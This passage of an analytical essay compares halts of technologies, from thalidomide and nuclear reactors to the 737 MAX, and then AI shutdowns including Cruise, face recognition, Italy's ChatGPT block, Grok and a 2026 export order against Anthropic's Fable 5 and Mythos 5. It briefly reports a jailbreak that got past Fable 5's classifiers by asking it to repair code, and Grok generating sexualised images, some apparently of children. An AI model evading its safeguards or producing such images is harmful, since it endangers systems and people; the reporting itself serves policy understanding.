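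An identifiable fault helps end a halt mainly because officials can announce that it has been fixed. Scheele could clear one polio manufacturer at a time, but Japan's ministry had no fault to fix. It was waiting for reassurance about symptoms that many unvaccinated teenagers also have, and no study could prove that the vaccine had never caused any of them. The AstraZeneca pause ended quickly despite similar uncertainty because governments had asked the EMA to weigh the risks by a set date and could act on its answer.

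An investigator can be trusted even if it shares the blame. The government office that licensed Cutter's vaccine had done so in only a few hours, and the FAA had approved both the DC-10 and the 737 MAX. But by 2019 other countries no longer accepted the FAA's word as they had in 1979, and the extra reviews it needed to regain their trust took time. Someone also has to be able to meet the condition for restarting. The FAA stated such a condition for both the DC-10 and the MD-11, but the MD-11 halt still lasted about five times as long.

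People with good reason to be angry can push to make a halt permanent. In April 2026, shortly before the MD-11 flew again, the office of Rep. McGarvey, Louisville's congressman, sent the FAA a letter urging it to ground the plane for good. The FAA cleared the plane anyway, and could defend that decision by pointing to a specific part and an approved repair.

### Confidence after the restart

Passengers seem to have quickly stopped avoiding the DC-10. *After the Crash* (Barnett and Lofaso, 1983) used airlines' market shares to estimate how many travellers had switched to other aircraft, correcting for other influences on traffic. It detected no resistance to the plane less than a year after the accident. That doesn't prove that everyone thought the DC-10 was safe, since many passengers choose a flight by its time and price and never check the model.

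People know which vaccine they are being offered, and confidence in AstraZeneca's fell sharply around the time of the pause. In YouGov polls from February and mid-March 2021, the share who considered it safe fell from 59 to 38 percent in Spain and from 54 to 36 percent in Italy. In Britain, which never paused, 77 percent still thought it safe. The polls can't separate the effect of the pause from that of the clots themselves, and Britons may have had more trust in a vaccine developed at Oxford to begin with. The United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days that April over similar clots. In a KFF poll afterwards, only 46 percent of Americans were confident it was safe, compared with 69 percent for each of its two main rivals.

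These figures can be reconciled with Jain and Lorgelly's finding that pausing AstraZeneca made no significant difference to vaccine uptake. People who distrusted one brand could take another. Doses were also scarce that spring, so a clinic could give a refused appointment to the next person in the queue, and the refusal would not appear in the totals. Switching was harder in countries with fewer alternatives. The Democratic Republic of Congo postponed its launch of the AstraZeneca vaccine in March, found that few people wanted it when vaccination began in April, and gave up about 1.3 million of its 1.7 million doses so that other countries could use them before they expired.

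The HPV vaccine shows how much may depend on what officials do during a scare. Irish parents heard claims much like those in Japan, and uptake in Ireland fell from 87 percent of eligible girls to about 50 percent by 2016. Ireland's health service kept recommending the vaccine and campaigned for it with doctors, cancer charities and Laura Brennan, a young woman dying of cervical cancer. Uptake was back above 70 percent within about three years. Japan's coverage, by contrast, was still well below its old level about two years after the health ministry resumed its recommendation. It had probably fallen so far not only because of fear but also because most local authorities had stopped sending families letters saying their daughters could have the vaccine for free.

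## Did the halts stop the most dangerous things?

To help judge how well officials aimed a halt, we can ask whether it stopped the component that caused the harm, what people used instead, and whether officials left worse hazards alone. The length of a halt is a poor guide to whether it made anyone safer.

The easiest thing to forget when judging a halt is the harm done by whatever replaces the technology. If a technology causes *h* deaths per unit of use and its substitute causes *s*, a halt saves *h* − *s* lives per unit, so it causes more deaths than it prevents if *s* is larger. Accident investigators can often estimate *h*, but to estimate the effect of the substitute, researchers have to work out what would have happened without the halt, and they often disagree about that.

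### Reactors and the fuels that replaced them

The tsunami at Fukushima flooded the backup generators that should have kept the reactors cool. No German reactor faced a comparable wave. Merkel's government chose the first seven reactors to close by age, which was a rough guide to how vulnerable they were to a plane crash. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission reported in May 2011 that four of the seven had no proven protection against even a small aircraft. The phase-out then closed the newer reactors as well.

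*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates what the closures cost by applying machine learning to hourly records of power plant operations. It predicts how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running, and compares that with the plant's actual output. Coal-fired plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The paper puts the social cost at €3 to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by the extra air pollution. A 2019 working paper version gave a higher figure of $12 billion a year (a little over €10 billion), with over 70 percent of it coming from about 1,100 extra deaths a year. People still quote the 1,100 deaths from that earlier estimate.

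Renewable power grew by more in the 2010s than nuclear power shrank, and coal burning fell too, as supporters of the phase-out point out. But with the reactors still running, the same wind farms could have displaced more coal. Germany might not have built as many wind and solar farms if it had kept its reactors. In that case the estimate is too high, and we can't tell by how much from hourly plant data.

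The range also leaves out any accidents the closures may have prevented. Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports them. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of Fukushima at ¥21.5 trillion, then about €175 billion. For the closures to be worth €3 billion a year, the reactors, if left open, would have had to cause such an accident every 58 years. For €8 billion, it would have had to be every 22 years. With about ten reactors involved, that is one accident per 220 to 580 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents on that scale, or one per 7,250. The German reactors would have had to be at least 12 times as accident-prone as the average.

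An accident in a more densely populated place could cost more. France's radiation safety institute has estimated that a major accident in France would cost about €430 billion. Using that figure cuts the multiple from 12 to five. The phase-out still fails the calculation, but by a small enough margin that someone who distrusts the historical record could reasonably disagree.

Japan's halt was better aimed at the danger, since its reactors stand on coasts and some were exposed to tsunamis. But it shut down well-protected reactors along with the exposed ones, and utilities burned imported fuel instead. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that electricity prices rose by up to 38 percent, with the largest rises in regions that had relied most on nuclear power. People used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper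 estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014, compared with 1,232 from the evacuation, and concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

That comparison is fragile. The 1,280 deaths come from 21 large cities with about 28 percent of Japan's population, so a national figure would be higher, but officials in Fukushima prefecture have since linked more than 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster. Neither count reflects the extra air pollution from burning fossil fuels or any accidents that the shutdown prevented. When the study appeared in a journal in 2021, its abstract omitted the comparison but kept the finding that higher electricity prices increased deaths in cold weather. Help with heating bills might have prevented many of those deaths without a reactor restart.

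### A vaccine and a crop that people went without

Japan suspended HPV vaccination although the vaccine had no known fault, and most girls who missed it had no substitute. Screening can catch cervical cancer early, but in 2019 only about 36 percent of Japanese women took part, and 15 percent of those aged 20 to 24, according to *Effectiveness of HPV vaccination against the development of high-grade cervical lesions*. Cervical cancer was also more common in Japan than in other rich countries, with 14.7 cases per 100,000 women a year, compared with 6.5 in the United States and 8.4 in Britain.

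Simms and colleagues (2020) simulated how HPV spreads, how it leads to cancer and how much screening and treatment help. They estimated that the collapse in Japan's vaccination from 2013 to 2019 would lead to 24,600 to 27,300 more cancers and 5,000 to 5,700 more deaths over the lifetimes of women born between 1994 and 2007 than if coverage had stayed at about 70 percent. *Potential for cervical cancer incidence and death resulting from Japan's current policy* gives slightly higher numbers for each birth year, using a much simpler model that assumes a woman's risk of cancer is proportional to her risk of infection.

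These are forecasts, since the oldest of the women are only in their early thirties. Early signs are consistent with the forecasts. *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void Left by Suspension* reports rising infection with HPV types 16 and 18, the most dangerous types, and more abnormal screening results at ages 20 and 21. Simms and colleagues estimated that a prompt catch-up campaign in 2020 could still have prevented more than half of the extra deaths, but Japan did not begin one until 2022.

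Golden Rice is harder to judge, because for most of its history it is unclear whether anyone halted it. Two added genes make its grains produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and a deficiency of that vitamin blinds and kills young children. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated what India lost by not having the rice. Earlier research had put India's burden of vitamin A deficiency at 2.3 million healthy life years annually, including about 71,600 child deaths. On pessimistic assumptions, the rice would save about 204,000 of those years annually. They compared introducing the rice in 2002 with introducing it in 2012, counting benefits indefinitely and discounting future years at 3 percent. The difference is the 1.4 million life years for which the paper is known. This figure measures the total loss from a ten-year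 delay, not the number of people who died in that decade.

Wesseler and Zilberman also calculated how large a cost the government must have feared from the rice to keep waiting. Immediate approval was worth $2.76 billion minus the feared cost. Waiting was worth about $1.07 billion, assuming a 50 percent chance that the fears would prove groundless and an average of ten years to find out. Waiting therefore made sense only if the feared cost was above about $1.7 billion. They treat this sum as a measure of the opponents' power, but a government might also wait because nobody has yet bred a variety that farmers want to plant.

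The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover took roughly that view in *Disembedding grain* (2016). Breeders were still struggling to make the rice yield as well as ordinary varieties, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*. They had not applied for approval in the Philippines, where the work was most advanced, and activists had destroyed only one of many test plots. The country had meanwhile cut vitamin A deficiency by other means. Stone and Glover later called the claim that the rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly", according to the university's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020).

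Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected to be ready by 2002 and that regulation slowed them down. Approval covers a single "event", one insertion of the genes at one place in the genome, so breeders had to cross one approved plant into local varieties instead of modifying many varieties at once. This is a fair criticism of the rules, but nobody knows when a good variety would have been ready under looser ones, so opponents can't be held responsible for the full 1.4 million life years.

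Golden Rice is a GM crop meant to prevent blindness. The Philippines permitted commercial growing in July 2021, and its Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, according to PhilRice, the government institute behind the local variety. The court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about environmental effects. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the Supreme Court was still reviewing PhilRice's appeal in December 2025. By then Filipino farmers were growing GM maize, a far more widespread crop that kept expanding despite the ruling, on 741,000 hectares.

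### Halts that hit the fault

The grounding of the 737 MAX stopped the planes that carried the MCAS software, while earlier 737s without it kept flying. Airlines replaced the grounded planes with those and other jets that had good safety records, or cancelled flights. The grounding's main weakness was that it came too late. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency let the plane fly while Boeing worked on the fix, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed about three months later.

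When Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in West Germany in October 1957, no agency there could refuse a new drug. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for nausea. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned Grünenthal that many mothers of babies with missing or shortened limbs had taken it. A Sunday newspaper printed the warning on 26 November, and the company withdrew the drug almost at once. By then it had injured about 10,000 children worldwide. The wave of birth defects in West Germany ended about nine months later, as expected if the drug was the cause.

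After thalidomide was withdrawn, some patients went back to barbiturates, which were more dangerous in an overdose, but that harm was small compared with the birth defects from thalidomide. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, under strict rules to keep pregnant women from taking it. Those rules were better targeted than the withdrawal because they stopped the dangerous use and allowed a beneficial one.

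In August 1998 the same agency licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. By July 1999 a national database held 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and can block the bowel. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to stop using RotaShield while it investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Later estimates put the risk at about one in 10,000 vaccinated infants.

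Halting RotaShield was reasonable for American children, because rotavirus sent tens of thousands of them to hospital each year but killed only a few dozen. Worldwide, it killed about 440,000 young children a year, or roughly one in every 300 born. Even if every case of intussusception had been fatal, vaccination in poor countries would have saved far more children than it killed. But their governments did not want a vaccine that the United States had rejected, and they had no alternative until two successors appeared in the mid-2000s. The makers first tested each successor on more than 60,000 infants, partly to detect a risk as small as RotaShield's. The halt stopped a faulty product, but it was bad for most of the children who needed protection from rotavirus.

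### What the reforms after Three Mile Island fixed

At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. A valve had stuck in much the same way 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, but nobody had warned the operators at Three Mile Island. In the spring of 1979 the NRC had the owners of the other Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut them down while they changed equipment and retrained operators. This halt addressed the cause of the accident more directly than the much better-known pause in licences for new plants.

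Most of the lasting reforms concerned how people ran the plants. The NRC required control rooms to show whether the valve was actually open. It also required utilities to rewrite their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first diagnosing the cause. More operators trained on simulators, and plants had to report their failures and study one another's.

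In December 1979 the utilities founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, visit and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the companies' chief executives, and the industry's mutual insurer uses them to set premiums. The utilities cooperated out of self-interest, since another accident at any plant could have closed every plant.

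Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Better equipment and longer experience contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the drop was due to INPO. Its inspections also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid. The damage had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped it. Still, these reforms dealt with the causes of the accident while most reactors kept running, so utilities did not have to burn more coal to replace their power.

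### Dangers that stayed in use for decades

Leaded petrol did provoke one sudden halt. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to tetraethyl lead, the lead additive in the petrol. Some had hallucinated, and newspapers called the product "loony gas". New York and several other places banned it, and its manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might still be harmful and asked for more research. Sales resumed in 1926.

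The halt addressed the danger to workers who handled the concentrated additive, and manufacturers did make that work safer. Exhaust fumes did greater harm by slowly damaging children's brains, at doses that made nobody visibly ill. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol only in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each.

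Coal smoke had an obvious trigger event too, the London smog of December 1952. It killed about 4,000 Londoners by the official estimate, and perhaps 12,000 by a later estimate that includes the following months. The government blamed influenza for many of the later deaths. Parliament passed a Clean Air Act in 1956, but towns took many years to create smokeless zones because millions of homes depended on coal fires.

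Ireland acted much faster in Dublin. It banned the sale of bituminous coal there in September 1990, and households could switch to smokeless fuels. Average smoke levels fell by about 70 percent. Researchers first credited the ban with 15 percent fewer deaths from respiratory disease and 10 percent fewer from heart disease and strokes. A later analysis confirmed the respiratory benefit but found that deaths from heart disease had been falling elsewhere in Ireland too. Even with the smaller benefit, the ban suggests a sudden halt can work against a slow harm if people have something safer to switch to.

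### How predictable the aim was

It is fairer to compare the halts by what officials knew when they acted, because decades later it is easy to tell a good halt from a bad one.

| Halt | Evidence of a specific fault at the time | Who decided, and on what basis | What people could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1961 | A rare and distinctive birth defect | Manufacturer, after a doctor's warning | Older sedatives |
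| RotaShield, 1999 | 15 reports of one bowel disorder | Health officials, then the manufacturer | Nothing until the mid-2000s |
| German reactors, 2011 | None that resembled Fukushima's | Federal government, citing Fukushima | Mostly coal power and imports |
| HPV vaccine, Japan, 2013 | None, only reports of unexplained pain | Health ministry, on its expert committee's advice | Nothing, for most girls |
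| 737 MAX, 2019 | Two similar crashes in five months | Aviation regulators, on flight data | Other airliners |
| Golden Rice, Philippines, 2024 | None | A court, citing uncertainty | Supplements and other foods |

The halts don't look arbitrary. Thalidomide, RotaShield and the 737 MAX each caused an unusual harm that investigators could trace to one product. The limb defects caused by thalidomide had been so rare that a single doctor could connect them to the drug, and satellite data showed that the two MAX flights that crashed had climbed and dived in similar ways. Lead, by contrast, slightly lowered the intelligence of millions of children, and no doctor could have recognised the cause in any one of them.

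A halt is more likely to stop the most dangerous things when a regulator can find the fault, although West Germany stopped thalidomide without such a regulator. Expert findings help only if the people who decide have to act on them. Japan's vaccine experts found no reason to suspend the HPV vaccine, but the ministry suspended its recommendation anyway. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission could tell a well-protected reactor from a poorly protected one, but the government had chosen which reactors to shut before the commission reported, and it later closed all of the country's reactors.

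Officials can usually predict the substitute as well, but often nobody has the job of considering it. A nuclear regulator isn't responsible for coal smoke, and American vaccine officials were responsible only for American children. Six famous cases can't establish a rule, and lesser-known halts may contradict it. But in early 2011 anyone could have checked which power stations would run if Germany closed its reactors, and whether the law required a fault in a reactor before it could be closed. The law did require one, which is one reason the shutdown at Biblis later failed in court.

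## Which deployed AI systems have been switched off, and what happened next?

Switching off an AI system takes much less work than closing a reactor. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off every user in an evening and restore access just as fast, and customers can often move to a rival product the same day. Since 2018, officials and companies have halted self-driving cars, face recognition, two chatbots and two frontier models. Public anger started fewer of these halts than one might expect from the history of nuclear power.

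### Robotaxis

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path, because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians away from crossings. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving, and the human operator was watching a television programme on a phone.

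Uber suspended its road tests immediately after one of its self-driving cars killed someone, and Arizona's governor withdrew the company's permission to test eight days after the crash. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months later, at low speed and with two people in each car, then sold its self-driving business to a rival in 2020. Other companies kept testing in Arizona, so the state's halt applied only to Uber. California later followed the same pattern when it suspended only Cruise.

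Robotaxis had opponents in San Francisco before Cruise's accident. In August 2023 a state regulator let Cruise and its competitor Waymo charge for driverless rides at any hour, over the objections of the city and its fire department, which complained that the cars got in the way of fire engines. Protesters immobilised cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. When a Cruise car collided with a fire engine a week after the decision, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had the company halve its fleet.

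On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and followed its usual routine of pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV said it saw video only up to the car's first stop and learned about the dragging from another agency, while Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it. The DMV obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. State rules allow an immediate suspension if a company's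 vehicles are unsafe or if it misrepresents safety information, and the DMV cited both grounds.

Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere in the United States, and in November it recalled 950 of them to correct the software. Its chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company admitted filing a false report with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. By then it had returned to a few cities with human drivers ready to take over. But General Motors, which had spent about $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing the cost and the competition.

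Much of that competition came from Waymo, which had kept operating on the same streets. General hostility to robotaxis was therefore probably not the deciding factor, since it would have stopped Waymo too. The DMV halted one company over its software and its lack of candour. The lack of candour probably did more lasting damage, because engineers could correct the software within weeks.

### Face recognition

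San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 in May 2019 to forbid city departments, including the police, to use face recognition. The vote followed a campaign by civil liberties groups, not an accident. The groups could point to research such as *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. It found error rates of up to 35 percent for darker-skinned women but under 1 percent for lighter-skinned men. Oakland, Boston and other cities passed similar bans. Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public. The San Francisco police were not using face recognition at the time, so the ban there took away little that was in use.

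The companies stopped much more abruptly. A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and protests spread across the country. On 8 June IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its product, Rekognition, and a day later Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it. Face recognition had played no part in Floyd's death, but the protests against the police made it embarrassing for the companies to have police departments as customers.

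Microsoft had made its restart conditional on a federal law, which Congress has never passed. Amazon, which had also hoped that Congress would act, extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021. IBM's position softened. In 2023 it won a contract to build a biometric system, including face matching, for Britain's interior ministry, though the company said this was consistent with its promise.

Several governments loosened their limits on police use of face recognition as worries about crime grew. In 2021, Virginia required local police to get the legislature's approval before using it, but a year later the state permitted many uses, with a minimum standard of accuracy. New Orleans banned it in December 2020, then in July 2022 let police use it again to investigate violent crimes. California's three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras lapsed at the start of 2023 because legislators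 did not renew it.

Even where bans on facial recognition lasted, police often got around them. Officers in San Francisco asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them, the Washington Post reported in 2024. Elsewhere, the large companies' withdrawal mostly changed which firms supplied the police, because police could still buy from companies that had not promised to stop selling the technology. One was Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet.

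### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, published its order against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. It acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets a national authority restrict or ban the processing of personal data. The authority's president signed the order alone, as its rules permit in urgent cases, and the other members later confirmed it. OpenAI faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover if it disobeyed.

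The order restricted the processing of data about people in Italy but did not require OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked access across the country because it had no quick way to run the service there without processing such data. There had been no popular campaign for a block. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, publicly called the order disproportionate, and no other EU country followed with a block, although several opened inquiries.

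ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to the Garante's demands by adding notices, forms and a button for Italian users to confirm their age. The changes were modest, and the underlying model stayed the same. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the original violations, and OpenAI said it would appeal. A month later the Garante blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek under the same power it had used to suspend ChatGPT.

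Italy's block on ChatGPT began suddenly and covered only one country, so economists could treat it as an experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Relative to output in other European countries, Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries that had tracked Italian behaviour before the block. Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, and made more use of Tor, a network with a similar effect.

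*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, published a year later by the same economists, complicated this result with data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. During the block, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The fall of one half is therefore not a safe estimate of the effect of losing ChatGPT. In both papers the effects were short-lived, which the increased use of VPNs and Tor helps explain.

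Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian firms whose work was more exposed to generative AI did about 9 percent worse during the block than shares in less exposed firms. That gap seems too large to be explained by four weeks without a chatbot that people could still reach through a VPN. Investors may also have feared a longer ban or more regulation.

### Grok in January 2026

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

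Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. Both used existing powers over online content. Malaysia's communications regulator had sent X two notices earlier that month and said the company's replies relied mainly on users to report abuse. The Philippines ordered a block a few days later.

xAI's first response, on 9 January, was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics said turned the abuse into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, whether or not the user paid. Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access by 23 January. Indonesia waited until 1 February and said it would block Grok again if the abuse resumed. Journalists who tested Grok after the change could still get some sexualised images out of it, so the governments had accepted a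 promise and a partial repair.

The blocks were poorly targeted. They cut off Grok's website and app, including all their harmless uses, but people in Malaysia could still reach the chatbot through X, where the images had been spreading. The blocks may have worked better as pressure on xAI, but Britain, the EU and California were investigating the company at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the three South-East Asian countries.

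### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defending their own systems. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. It had set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

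Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about another subject, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). The officials encouraged Jassy to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. At least five other companies also raised concerns with the administration that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

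Accounts of the next day differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said it got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". The order itself came by letter late that afternoon, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

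The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). It did not order the company to switch the models off. American law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the requirement covered a Canadian working in Chicago and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but not citizens or lawful permanent residents.

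Customers inside the United States lost access because Lutnick's order depended on nationality and immigration status, which Anthropic could not check in time. Blocking foreign countries would have left Anthropic in breach every time a foreign student in Boston opened the app. OpenAI had satisfied the Garante, the Italian regulator, by blocking Italy, because that order depended on where people were.

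### Whether the law allowed it

The order rested on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a company to get a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It does so with an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public consultation. The department had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to restrict access to an AI model.

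The main legal question is whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The user gets answers but never sees the model's weights, the numbers another company would need to run it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it "a considerable stretch" to call that a release of technology. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

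The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a company asks a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If foreign companies can copy a model's abilities that way, access to the model gives them much of what its weights would. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States still don't cover that version.

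Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority plausible. The weights fit the definition of controlled technology well, and so might answers that help someone build a cyberweapon. But controlling the weights would not have affected ordinary users, and controlling dangerous answers would justify cutting off all foreigners only if Anthropic's safeguards didn't work. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to restrict people from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

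### What the jailbreak had shown

David Sacks, an administration adviser, said the jailbreak had enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique, essentially asking Fable 5 to read some code and repair its flaws. The company later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5.

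Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others supported it. The company shared the report with Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

The government has published less of its case. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked who had made that evaluation, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, it is hard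 to see how the jailbreak alone justified an order that took effect the same evening.

Officials may have been more worried about Mythos 5 than about the jailbreak. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model, and then added about 50 more. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, one of them was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. That would explain why the letter named both models and mentioned foreign military intelligence, neither of which follows from a jailbreak of Fable 5.

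### What users did

Customers still had Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors, so many could keep working with a slightly less capable model. The loss was harder on security teams, because a halt meant to prevent attacks had also removed a means of defence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described how the withdrawal had stunted allies' cyber capabilities.

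Nobody has measured the effect on users as economists did in Italy. VPNs did not help this time, because Anthropic had disabled the models everywhere. The clearest response was advice to depend less on any one supplier. Three days after the order, Thailand's cybersecurity agency told organisations to look at alternative models (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Suspends Latest AI Models Following U.S. Government Control Measures*, 2026). The lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh advised companies to plan for the possible loss of a model, but conceded in *Thought for the week* that keeping several models ready could be costly and inefficient. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) noted that many contracts cover outages of a few hours and the permanent loss of a service, but not an 18-day suspension by government order.

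### How service resumed

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Two days later four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what would end the restriction and who would decide. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether the department had held other models to the same standard. They asked for an answer by 26 June.

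On that date Lutnick instead sent Anthropic a letter allowing a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first because the government could name the people who would use it. Fable 5 could not return until Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

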